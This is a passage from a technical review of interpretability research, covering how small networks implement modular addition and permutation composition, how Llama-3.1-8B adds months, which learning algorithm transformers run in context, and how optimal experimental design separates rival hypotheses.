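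They also measured how similarly a score responds to a small change in the first number's stored point and to the same change in the second number's point. The two effects should be the same if the network only adds the points, but if it multiplies them, the effect of changing one depends on the other. The similarity was 99% with fixed attention and 33% with learned attention.

Fitting a formula to the scores is a less reliable test. With a single circle left in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores, but the clock formula still explained 75%. A researcher who tried only the clock formula might have accepted it. Even if a network followed the pizza formula exactly, the clock formula would explain about 81% of the variance, because the pizza formula's extra factor, $|\cos|$, has an average of $2/\pi$ over a full turn, the average of $\cos^2$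 is $1/2$, and $(2/\pi)^2 \div 1/2 \approx 0.81$. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) therefore checked which frequencies their networks used and whether separate training runs agreed, as well as fitting a formula. They found no pizza computation.

### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), that clock and pizza are versions of a single algorithm, which they compared to the Chinese remainder theorem. That theorem shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In their account, the neurons of each frequency narrow the answer to a group of candidates that are neighbours on that frequency's circle, and only the right answer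 belongs to every group.

This account predicts that the number of frequencies will grow with the logarithm of the modulus, and it did in networks of both of Zhong's designs and in simpler networks without attention. But the account doesn't specify how a network computes each frequency's contribution. McCracken and colleagues compare clock and pizza to two programs that follow the same search procedure but store their data differently. If that comparison holds, clock and pizza can both be instances of the general algorithm and still be rivals at the finer level of detail that Zhong's team had in mind.

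Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and argued that the clock algorithm does not arise naturally in these networks. They started from the finding that a neuron in the first hidden layer usually receives an input of the form

$$\cos(wa + \phi) + \cos(wb + \psi),$$

where $\phi$ and $\psi$ are fixed shifts. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) likewise describes neurons that each respond to a single frequency. The team proved that if $\phi=\psi$ in every neuron of a given frequency, two numbers determine all of those neurons' inputs. These are $\cos wa + \cos wb$ and $\sin wa + \sin wb$, the coordinates that the pizza algorithm uses. If the shifts are unrelated, four numbers are necessary, namely the separate coordinates of $a$ and $b$. In neither case do the inputs form the clock's circle.

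They then downloaded two of Zhong's trained networks, one of each kind. In both, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the inputs to neurons of one frequency, and the points filled a disc, as in the pizza algorithm. This is good evidence that the supposed clock network also begins mostly by adding points.

The evidence that the two kinds of network are the same is weaker. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeated Zhong's measurements on many new networks. Neither measurement separated the two designs in every case, and they concluded that the designs are very close. Yet on the measurement that compares changes to the two points, the distance between the designs was 0.78, while the largest distance between any two designs was 1.35. They also found that some neurons in networks with learned attention carry an additional term that depends directly on $a+b$. Multiplying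 points can produce such a term before the first hidden layer, but adding them cannot.

Their broader claim is that all these networks compute the same map, which takes a pair of points on a circle to the point for their sum. But that map is just modular addition described geometrically. Any network that stores numbers on circles and adds them correctly computes it, so sharing the map does not show that two networks add in the same way.

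A mixture of the two algorithms fits the evidence best. Networks with learned attention seem to compute mostly by adding points and partly by multiplying, which is consistent with Zhong's suggestion that hybrids exist. McCracken's team nearly tested how much the multiplication matters. They replaced first-layer neurons with fitted curves that contain no products of $a$ and $b$, and the networks stayed accurate under many training settings. But clock and pizza are both accurate, so accuracy can't distinguish them. Comparing the scores before and after the replacement would be more informative. If multiplication in learned attention keeps the scores from depending on $a-b$, they should start to depend on it after the replacement.

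The number of neurons that take part doesn't identify the algorithm either. Sager and colleagues changed only how training distributes corrections among neurons, which raised the effective number of neurons in one layer from about 154 to 254 out of 256. By their checks, the algorithm stayed the same.

### Multiplying permutations

Another dispute concerned networks that learn to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a set of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations. The network receives two of them, $x$ and $y$, and has to output the permutation that has the same effect as doing $y$ and then $x$. Two teams studied this task with the same network design, which had one hidden layer, and reported different algorithms.

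Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explain the network using representation theory, in which permutations are written as matrices and multiplying the matrices combines the permutations. They propose that the network turns $x$ and $y$ into matrices, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix of each candidate $z$. The comparison uses the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With the simplest such matrices, the trace of "do $y$, then $x$, then undo $z$" counts the objects that end up where they started, which is 5 for the right answer and at most 3 for any other.

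They had several kinds of evidence. For instance, the account predicts that the network's scores are sums of these traces. They also found that each neuron's weights were combinations of entries from a single kind of matrix. But they didn't work out how the hidden layer performs the multiplication.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, found that each neuron treats sets of permutations alike. A typical set, called a coset, contains the 24 permutations that send object 2 to place 4. On their account, a neuron's two inputs cancel when the combined permutation belongs to its set; otherwise, the neuron favours candidates outside the set. Together, many such neurons leave only one answer. The researchers supported this account with experiments that altered the network's internal states.

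Both teams were right about the individual neurons. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks on this task and found both patterns in all of them. But neither account fully explained how the neurons work together.

For the commonest kind of matrix, we can describe the circuit that Wu and Jaburi's team found without any matrices. Give each of the five places a number, $t_1$ to $t_5$, all different. There is one neuron for every combination of an object $j$ and a final place $i$, which makes 25. The permutation $y$ moves object $j$ to place $y(j)$. To finish in place $i$, the object must be in place $x^{-1}(i)$ before $x$ moves it. The neuron subtracts the number of the first place from the number of the second and turns a negative result into zero:

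$$\max\big(0,\; t_{x^{-1}(i)} - t_{y(j)}\big).$$

The network subtracts this amount from the score of every candidate that sends $j$ to $i$. A candidate $z$ therefore loses, in total,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{5} \max\big(0,\; t_{x^{-1}(z(j))} - t_{y(j)}\big).$$

The loss is zero for the right answer, because the two places are the same for every object. If a candidate answer is wrong, some of the differences aren't zero. The five differences add up to zero, because both sets of places include each place once, so at least one difference is positive and the candidate loses points.

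The neuron reflects the cosets, because it treats all permutations with the same $y(j)$ alike. It also reflects the representation theory, because its weights are entries of permutation matrices combined with the numbers $t$. In the coset account, the two inputs cancel at the right time, but the account does not specify their values otherwise. A network with badly chosen values would add poorly separated scores.

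The new account also explained why networks learn one kind of four-by-four matrix far more often than another of the same size, which had been puzzling under the representation-theory account. The smallest complete circuit takes 25 neurons for the common kind and 100 for the rare one.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Experiments on internal states had not been enough to decide between the accounts. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated Stander's interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the results were in the same direction as before. They therefore tested each explanation by how much it helps to prove that the network is accurate.

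Anyone can establish the accuracy by running all 14,400 pairs of permutations. A good explanation should make this faster, because it says which parts of the computation repeat. The procedure is:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads the best wrong answer in the idealised network.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
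4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible difference. The real network must get these right.

The percentage counted in the last step is a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Under the new explanation, the idealised network behaves the same way for every pair, so one run is enough to check it.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every pair | 100% | 2.20 s |
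| New explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Coset explanation | 0% | not reported |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks and close to zero for roughly half. Wu and Jaburi's team found that many of the failed networks departed from the explanation in identifiable ways. In some, the numbers $t$ differed from neuron to neuron, and in others, some of the necessary neurons were missing. Among the networks without these faults, the guarantee averaged 91.7%.

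Both earlier observations held in all 100 networks, so neither could have revealed the gap that the attempt at proof exposed. For the networks with a high guarantee, the proof also covers every input, whereas intervention experiments usually cover only a sample.

A guarantee of 0% is weak evidence against the coset account, however. Turning an informal explanation into a program requires assumptions about whatever the explanation leaves unspecified. Wu and Jaburi's team made worst-case assumptions, and they accept that some may have been stricter than necessary. A high guarantee shows that an explanation captures enough of the network to account for its accuracy, but a rival explanation might do this too.

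### Six months after August

Researchers can inspect every neuron in a small network. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar dispute in a much larger network, the language model Llama-3.1-8B, which has about eight billion parameters. The researchers asked it questions such as "What month is six months after August?"

Earlier researchers had found that language models arrange the months in a circle. This suggested that the model finds the month six months after August by moving six steps round the circle, which is addition modulo 12. The rival explanation is that the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only then converts 14 into February.

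Both explanations predict the same correct answer to every question. For example, two months after January and three months after December are both March, though the sums are 1 + 2 = 3 and 12 + 3 = 15. Interchange interventions between two such questions don't distinguish the explanations either, because moving the state that carries the answer should make the model say "March" whether that state stands for 3 or for 15.

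The model was always right when the sum was 12 or less but only 55% of the time when the sum was larger. This is a clue to its algorithm, because on a circle, passing December should be no harder than passing June. But questions with large sums also tend to involve adding more months, which might be harder for some other reason.

The researchers also checked when the circle appears. Using distributed alignment search, they found that the model combines the month and the number at layer 18, at the last word position. Up to that point, they could replace the month or the number separately. Just after it, their success at replacing the month fell by about 80 percentage points, and they could replace the answer instead. But they couldn't reliably find a circle of answer months at that position until layers 22 to 25. This is evidence against the model using a month circle at layer 18, although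 the method might have missed a circle arranged differently.

### Reading the state out as a number

The most informative experiment changed the readout, the part of the computation that turns an internal state into an answer. Feucht and her co-authors took the state from a month question and put it into an ordinary addition prompt, such as "5+9=", so that the later layers had to produce a number. The states for 3 and 15 should give the same number if the model had added modulo 12, and different numbers if it had calculated the ordinary sum.

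Transferring states from questions with the same answer month but different sums made the model produce different numbers, and in over 60% of cases the number was the predicted sum. Always guessing the same sum would succeed at most about 4% of the time, because no sum occurs in more than 12 of the 288 questions. The transferred state never made the model answer with a month.

For questions such as "What month is twenty months after October?", where the sum is 30 (10 + 20) and the answer is June, the transferred state still produced the correct sum in 63% of interventions when the model had answered wrongly. The model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the total into a month. If it had added modulo 12 instead, there would be no obvious reason for the state behind a wrong month to produce the right total.

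Transfers in the opposite direction worked too. When the researchers moved the state from "6+8=" into a month question, the model tended to answer "February". Transfers into month questions succeeded about as often as the model answers those questions correctly by itself. The success rate was at least 40% for weekdays, hours and months.

The calculation does use circles, but they are circles for numbers. The model represents the sum on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, much as the small networks combine several frequencies. 3 and 15 would share a point on a circle of period 12, but not on one of period 10. The team traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Zeroing all the other neurons in the layer's MLP block instead lowered it only to 86%.

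### Doubts about the transfer

The 60% figure includes some answers that were exactly 100 too large, such as 114 instead of 14. The researchers suggest that the transferred state may not specify a hundreds digit, because month questions never require one. Counting these answers as successes is lenient, but it doesn't unfairly favour ordinary addition over addition modulo 12, which would give 2 in this example.

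A learned subspace can also create the effect that a researcher is looking for, as happened with the false carry feature in this model. That is less likely here because the team learned one subspace from month questions and another from addition prompts, then used both together for the transfers. They did not train either subspace to make a month question produce 15 instead of 3.

The transferred state is unlikely to contain the month and the number separately, with the addition prompt's later layers adding them. The researchers' ability to replace the month fell sharply after layer 18, and zeroing the 28 neurons caused damage, which both count against this explanation. If it were true, the case would resemble BERT's, where a subspace that seemed to hold a relation between two words held the words themselves.

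The weekday results are weaker. Numbers from weekday questions were consistently shifted by 4, as though Monday were 5. The team built this shift into its predictions for transfers, but in another experiment, which set the sum directly on the number circles, counting Saturday as 0 worked best. The team says it doesn't understand how the model numbers the days. When setting the sum directly, it also had to make the inserted signal ten times its normal size, so that experiment is less useful as evidence about how the model normally works.

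More than a third of the transfers from month questions failed, so the model may sometimes use another method, or the transfer may lose information. Feucht and colleagues didn't study how the later layers turn 14 into February, and they tested only one model. A question such as "What month is four months before July?" might depend on a different mechanism.

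## Telling learning algorithms apart in transformers that learn from their prompt

The small transformers in the previous section learned one operation during training. A transformer can also learn a new task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning. This learning must happen in the activations, and researchers disagree about which algorithm carries it out.

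Researchers mostly study this question with linear regression, because statisticians know exactly how the usual algorithms behave on it. The prompt lists examples $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$ followed by a new input $x$, and the transformer has to predict its $y$. Each output is a weighted sum of the numbers in the input, $y = w\cdot x$, sometimes with added noise. The coefficients $w$ change from prompt to prompt. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) set the usual conditions, with 20 numbers per input and both inputs and coefficients drawn from a standard normal distribution.

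### The candidates

Write $X$ for the matrix with one example input per row, $Y$ for the column of outputs, and $S$ for $X^\top X$. The least-squares estimate, which minimises the squared error on the examples, is $S^{-1}X^\top Y$. Researchers have proposed four main candidates for what the transformer does:

- **Gradient descent** starts from $w_0 = 0$ and repeatedly takes a small step that reduces the squared error, $w_{k+1} = w_k + \eta\,(X^\top Y - S w_k)$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
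- **The iterative Newton method** improves an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $S$, using $M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k$ and $w_k = M_k X^\top Y$.
- **Ridge regression** penalises large coefficients, which gives $(S + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$ for a penalty of size $\lambda$.
- **Bayesian averaging** starts with a prior probability for each possible $w$, updates the probabilities using the examples, and takes the average.

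Suppose each input is a single number and the prompt contains the examples (1, 2.2) and (2, 3.9). Then $S = 5$, $X^\top Y = 10$, and the least-squares coefficient is 2. The candidates give these estimates:

| Algorithm | Estimates of the coefficient |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent, step size 0.1 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, … |
| Newton, starting from $M_0 = 0.1$ | 1, 1.5, 1.875, 1.992, … |
| Ridge regression, $\lambda = 1$ | 1.67 |
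| Bayesian averaging, if only 1 and 2.5 are possible | 2.30 |

The last row assumes that both coefficients are equally likely at first and that the noise has a variance of 1.

### When they give the same answer

Ridge regression and Bayesian averaging often give the same estimate. If the prior on each coefficient is normal with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, and the noise is normal with variance $\sigma^2$, the Bayesian average is the ridge estimate with $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$. Without noise, $\lambda$ is zero and ridge regression becomes least squares. Gradient descent and Newton's method also converge to the least-squares answer. If there are fewer examples than coefficients, many coefficient vectors $w$ fit perfectly, but all these methods give the one with the smallest norm.

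Gradient descent can give the same answer as ridge regression even when it is stopped early. In the example above, one step with a step size of 1/6 gives 1.67, the ridge estimate. With more than one coefficient, one step can still match ridge regression if the inputs vary equally in every direction, which is nearly true of a long list of ordinary Gaussian inputs. A transformer that matches one of these algorithms on such prompts therefore matches several of them.

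### Inputs that separate gradient descent from Newton's method

The two iterative methods behave differently when the inputs vary much more in one direction than in another. Suppose that $S$ has eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, meaning that the examples carry a hundred times as much information about the strong direction as about the weak one. Take a step size of 1 and no noise. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the error in a direction with eigenvalue $s$ by $1 - s$. The error in the strong direction vanishes after one step. In the weak direction it shrinks by a factor of only 0.99 per step, so after ten steps

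$$0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$$

of it remains.

For Newton's method, write $R_k = I - M_k S$ for the share of the error that remains. Substituting the update rule gives

$$R_{k+1} = I - 2M_kS + M_kSM_kS = R_k^2.$$

The remaining error squares at every iteration. Starting from $M_0 = I$, it is 0.99 in the weak direction, and after ten iterations it is

$$0.99^{2^{10}} = 0.99^{1024} \approx 0.00003.$$

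| Iterations | Gradient descent | Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.00003 |

The new input must also point at least partly in the weak direction. If it points only in the strong direction, both methods predict correctly, so the prompt can't distinguish them.

The calculation also shows that, when both methods start as above, $k$ Newton iterations give exactly the same answer as $2^k$ steps of gradient descent. So the table distinguishes the two methods only if we limit the number of gradient descent steps. Researchers get that limit from the network's depth, by assuming that one layer can carry out only a few steps.

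### Evidence from outputs

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compared a transformer's predictions with those of textbook algorithms. On noiseless regression problems with eight coefficients, a 16-layer transformer closely matched least squares for almost any number of examples. As noise increased, the ridge penalty that best fitted the transformer's predictions also increased, and it always matched the Bayes-optimal penalty.

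The best match also depended on depth. One-layer networks were closest to a single step of gradient descent, though not close in absolute terms. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares. This looks like a switch between algorithms, but it could also be one iterative algorithm that gets further in a deeper network. An iterative method that starts from zero and stops early underestimates the coefficients, as ridge regression does.

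### Evidence from comparing layers with steps

Akyürek and colleagues also found that, on problems with four coefficients, a small probe could recover $X^\top Y$ from around layer 7 of the network and the least-squares coefficients from around layer 12. Probes did much worse on a control network whose coefficients never changed, so the information probably came from in-context learning. But gradient descent and ridge regression both use $X^\top Y$ and end with a coefficient vector, so finding these quantities doesn't favour either algorithm.

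Comparing the algorithms' speeds is more informative. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a 12-layer transformer on problems with 20 coefficients. They froze it and fitted a new linear readout to each layer to see what the network would predict if it stopped there. For each layer, they then found the number of steps at which each algorithm's errors most resembled the layer's. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. The matching number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

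They repeated the experiment with inputs like those in the calculation above. Half the eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance were 100 and half were 1. They chose the directions at random for each prompt so that the network could not learn a fixed correction. Gradient descent needed 2,000 steps to converge, but the transformer still did about as well as 21 Newton iterations, as it had with ordinary inputs.

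This is strong evidence against one step of plain gradient descent per layer, but weaker evidence for Newton's method. BFGS, another method that corrects for curvature, matched the layers in the same linear way, so Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some method of this kind, known as a second-order method.

They also proved that a transformer can run Newton's method, by constructing one that does $k$ iterations in $k + 8$ layers. Their trained network must work differently, because the construction would need 29 layers for 21 iterations and the trained network has only 12. The construction also doesn't use the outputs $Y$ until its last five layers, so a linear readout from its middle layers would give no useful predictions. In the trained network, predictions read out from the middle layers improved steadily with depth. Such proofs can't settle the dispute, because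 *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) gives constructions for ridge regression and least squares as well.

Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024) then proved, in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, that GD++ can converge at the same rate as Newton's method, so a transformer that converges at that rate could be running either one. GD++ is a variant of gradient descent that earlier researchers had described some deep transformers as running. At every step it also multiplies the inputs by $I - \gamma S$, which shrinks the strong directions more than the weak ones. With $\gamma = 0.5$, eigenvalues of $S$ of 1 and 0.01 become 0.25 and about 0.0099, so their ratio falls from 100 to about 25 in one step.

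### Evidence from changing the network

The GD++ description comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, who had the most direct evidence for gradient descent. They studied linear attention, a simplified form of attention that leaves out the usual softmax function. After one step of gradient descent from zero, the prediction for a new input $x$ is

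$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x).$$

Here the squared error is averaged over the $n$ examples. A linear attention layer can directly compute the sum of the examples' outputs, each weighted by how similar its input is to the new input.

A trained one-layer network gave almost the same predictions as this formula on 10,000 new problems. Von Oswald and colleagues pointed out that the algorithms could still differ, so they also manipulated the network. After they corrected for an arbitrary scaling, the trained weights matched the constructed ones, and a network with the average of the two sets performed just as well. When they applied the trained layer repeatedly, with smaller steps, the error fell as it does in gradient descent. The trained layer and gradient descent also got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training.

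There is therefore a good case that a single linear layer performs gradient descent. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues supported it by proving that the best possible single layer performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which scales the step differently in different directions.

The evidence is weaker for deeper networks. They outperformed plain gradient descent with one step per layer, so von Oswald's team introduced GD++. A five-layer network matched GD++ almost perfectly after the team tuned ten parameters, but averaging the trained and constructed weights now made the network worse. The match was also weaker with standard softmax attention.

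An interchange intervention could help to separate GD++ from the Newton construction, because they treat the example outputs differently. GD++ subtracts what it has already explained from each output, while the Newton construction leaves the outputs unchanged until the end. Take the earlier prompt, with outputs 2.2 and 3.9, as the base, and the same inputs with doubled outputs, 4.4 and 7.8, as the source. The least-squares coefficients are 2 and 4. Suppose we swap the states that hold the outputs when GD++ has explained half of each coefficient:

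- Under GD++, the new input's position already holds a prediction based on a coefficient of 1 from the base. The source's remaining outputs add 2, so the final prediction should correspond to a coefficient of 3.
- Under the Newton construction, the network uses the source's outputs in full, so the prediction should correspond to a coefficient of 4.

The test would be less clear if the trained network had already copied the outputs to other positions.

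### Inputs unlike those in training

Multiplying every output in the prompt by ten makes the predictions of gradient descent, Newton's method and ridge regression exactly ten times as large, and their squared errors 100 times as large. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) made the coefficients ten times as large as in training, and the squared error of a 12-layer transformer grew by a factor of 100 million, an increase that no exact version of these algorithms could produce.

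Liu and colleagues also found that extra depth eventually stops helping. On noiseless problems with five coefficients, transformers at first improved with depth faster than gradient descent improves with steps, as in Fu's experiments. But 64 layers did hardly better than 32, and the error levelled off at almost a million times the error gradient descent can reach. The team attributes this to multiplication, which all these algorithms need. They proved that a single softmax attention layer can't even square a number exactly. A network could therefore be approximating one of the algorithms within the range of numbers it was trained on and failing outside that range.

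In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) changed the directions of the inputs instead of their size. They trained a transformer on regression problems with 20 coefficients, using only inputs from a random 10-dimensional subspace. The transformer failed on inputs from the full 20-dimensional space, where least squares still worked. Restricting the coefficients instead of the inputs gave similar results.

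Bayesian averaging over the training tasks predicts the failure on new coefficients but not the failure on new inputs. If all the training coefficients lie in a subspace, the best Bayesian prediction assumes that new ones will too. Restricting the inputs justifies no such assumption. However, it means that training never tested the network's weights for the missing directions, so the network might do something close to least squares in the ten directions covered in training and something arbitrary in the rest. Hill and colleagues have refuted the claim that the transformer runs a general regression algorithm, but a claim restricted to inputs like those in training could survive. It would have to be approximate, because even on such inputs the transformer's error levelled off orders of magnitude above that of least squares.

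Another way to choose inputs is to search for small changes that cause large errors. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a 2024 study that did this for in-context regression. Changes that caused large errors in one transformer often did not do so in the classical algorithms, or even in another transformer trained from a different random start. So two transformers that behave alike on ordinary prompts may still differ from each other and from the classical algorithms.

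### Which training leads to which algorithm

The training tasks influence which algorithm a transformer resembles. When training reuses a fixed set of coefficient vectors, a memorising strategy averages over just those vectors, while a generalising strategy uses ridge regression, which allows any coefficients. The two strategies can be told apart by their estimates on prompts with new coefficients. For example, if the only training coefficients were 1 and 2.5, and the examples in a new prompt are (1, 4) and (2, 8), the memorising strategy estimates 2.5 and ridge regression with a penalty of 1 estimates 3.33.

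*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) found that transformers trained on few tasks memorise them. Above 64 tasks, their predictions moved towards ridge regression, and above roughly 2,900, they learned much as if the supply of tasks were unlimited. According to *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), a transformer trained on an intermediate number of tasks first approaches ridge regression, then turns to memorising as training continues.

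Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain both effects as a trade-off. Memorising fits the training data better but is more complex, because it requires a list of every task. The transformer uses the simpler strategy early in training, then shifts to memorising as evidence accumulates and the better fit outweighs the complexity. More tasks make the list longer and delay the shift. Their formula for this trade-off predicts the transformer's output as a weighted average of the two strategies. With three fitted parameters, it explained on average 97% of the variance in the outputs on linear regression.

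The formula does not use the network's weights or activations. It describes the transformer's predictions very well, but a transformer could produce that weighted average without computing the two strategies separately. Ridge regression can also be computed in several ways, including approximately by an iterative method. These results therefore narrow down which function the network computes, but Fu's and von Oswald's teams were arguing about the steps it uses to compute that function.

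Other training choices do affect the steps. In *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025), the transformer writes out successive estimates of the coefficients before giving its answer. When gradient descent supplied the training targets, each written step came to match one gradient descent update. *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026) added a second stage of training on the true coefficients. The transformer then switched to heavy-ball acceleration, a faster method that adds part of the previous step to the next one. Writing out the estimates makes these algorithms much easier to tell apart, because researchers can compare every step directly.

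The architecture also matters. With one coefficient, the least-squares solution is $\sum x_i y_i$ divided by $\sum x_i^2$. Gradient descent uses repeated multiplication and addition instead of division, but *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes a transformer that can approximate the division itself. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) reports a proof that softmax attention, trained on tasks with a shared structure, performs ridge regression on that structure.

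The true algorithm might also be missing from the list of candidates. Vladymyrov and colleagues trained linear transformers on prompts with different amounts of noise. The networks learned a method that combines momentum with a correction for the noise level, and it outperformed GD++ and several versions of ridge regression.

### Pretrained language models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small transformers trained only on regression. Language models are trained to predict text, and their ability to learn from examples in the prompt is a by-product. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022), Dai, Sun and colleagues argued that language models also perform a kind of gradient descent. They pointed out that attention and gradient descent can take a similar mathematical form, and found that putting examples in a GPT model's prompt affected its behaviour in much the same way as training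 on them.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, made a similar comparison with the language model LLaMa-7B and found that prompting and training changed its output probabilities differently. They also objected that the weights in the theoretical constructions have properties that real language models' weights lack. They concluded that the equivalence was still an open hypothesis. *From Words to Numbers* (2024), which showed that GPT-4 and Claude 3 can do regression from examples in a prompt, still described the question as a matter of debate.

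The findings on small transformers therefore don't yet carry over to language models. They show that attention can support several learning algorithms and that training determines which one appears, but language models are trained very differently. One complication is their prior knowledge. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) reports that language models use the names of variables when they predict numbers. A researcher could give a model the same numbers under different names, such as height and weight in one prompt and two meaningless labels in another. Gradient descent, Newton's method and ridge regression with a fixed penalty use only the numbers, so each predicts the same answer for both prompts. If the model's answer changes, none of them is a complete explanation, although Bayesian averaging could still fit if the names determine the prior.

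## How to design inputs that separate two hypotheses

Most of the decisive tests of network algorithms have come from someone noticing a difference between two particular hypotheses, such as how fast gradient descent and Newton's method converge. Statisticians developed general methods for finding such tests, and psychologists later used them to compare models of memory. The methods suit neural networks because a researcher can compute what each hypothesis predicts for millions of inputs before running the network.

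### Testing where the best version of the rival fails

People forget quickly at first and then more slowly. Two popular models describe the probability of recalling an item after $t$ seconds with an exponential curve, $ae^{-bt}$, and a power curve, $a(t+1)^{-b}$. Drawing one curve of each kind and testing where they are furthest apart is not enough, because supporters of the losing curve can choose new values of $a$ and $b$ after seeing the results.

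In 1975, Anthony Atkinson and Valerii Fedorov introduced a criterion that allows for this, called T-optimality. The experimenter assumes that one model is true, with particular parameter values, and chooses the test times at which even the best-fitting version of the rival has a large error:

$$\max_{t_1,\dots,t_n}\;\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\eta_{\text{true}}(t_i)-\eta_{\text{rival}}(t_i,\theta)\big]^2.$$

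Here $\eta$ is a model's prediction and $\theta$ stands for the rival's parameters.

For example, suppose that recall starts at 100% and really does fall exponentially, halving every 10 seconds. The rival is a power curve that also starts at 100%, so it has only $b$ to adjust:

| Times tested (seconds) | True recall | Best power curve | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 and 10 | 0.71, 0.50 | 0.64, 0.56 | 0.007 |
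| 10 and 40 | 0.50, 0.06 | 0.37, 0.21 | 0.040 |
| 3 and 40 | 0.81, 0.06 | 0.60, 0.25 | 0.082 |

A single test time can't separate the two hypotheses, because some power curve passes through any one point. If the longest possible delay is 40 seconds, the best pair of test times is about 3 and 40 seconds, because a power curve that falls slowly enough to match the result at 3 seconds is far too high at 40.

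*A design criterion for symmetric model discrimination based on flexible nominal sets* points out that the experimenter has to know the true model and its parameters to design the experiment that is supposed to reveal them. One remedy is to run the experiment in stages and update the assumed parameters after each stage, which *Impact of the Error Structure on the Design and Analysis* considers for enzyme models.

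With more than two models, the experimenter also has to decide which differences matter. *Optimizing experimental designs for model selection of ion channel drug-binding mechanisms* compares 15 models of how drugs bind to a cell's ion channels, and looks for the experiment that maximises the median difference between the predictions of pairs of models. That makes a typical pair easier to tell apart, but the two most similar models could still give nearly the same predictions. If those two are the most plausible, maximising the smallest difference would be safer.

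### Expected information

George Box and William Hill had proposed a different criterion in 1967, which is to choose the experiment that should most reduce our uncertainty about which model is right. For two models with probabilities $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, their measure is

$$\pi_1\pi_2\left[\sum_y p_1(y)\ln\frac{p_1(y)}{p_2(y)}+\sum_y p_2(y)\ln\frac{p_2(y)}{p_1(y)}\right],$$

where $p_1(y)$ and $p_2(y)$ are the probabilities that the models give to a result $y$. Each sum is the average evidence that one test gives for a model when that model is true. The unit is the nat, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.72.

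Suppose two hypotheses about a network predict opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, and the network follows the true hypothesis 95% of the time. The expected evidence from one test is then

$$0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.95}=0.90\times 2.94=2.65\text{ nats}.$$

If both hypotheses are equally likely beforehand, the Box and Hill measure is 1.32 nats. This is an upper bound on the expected reduction in uncertainty, which here is 0.49 nats. No test could remove 1.32 nats, because two equally likely hypotheses involve only $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, of uncertainty.

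Computers have since made it practical to calculate the expected reduction itself, known as the mutual information between the model and the result. Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung, in *Adaptive Design Optimization in Experiments with People*, use the formula

$$\sum_m p(m)\sum_y p(y\mid m)\,\ln\frac{p(m\mid y)}{p(m)},$$

which compares each model's probability before and after the result. Unlike criteria built on pairs of models, it handles any number of models at once.

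In 2009, Jay Myung and Mark Pitt applied optimal design to models of retention and categorization. They scored each possible experiment by how well a standard model-selection criterion would perform on its data, and found designs more informative than those in published studies.

### Choosing the next test from the last result

An adaptive experiment repeats the calculation after every stage. In *Better data with fewer participants and trials*, Cavagnaro, Tang and colleagues (2009) simulated a person whose memory followed an exponential curve. At each stage, their program chose one delay and collected 30 answers.

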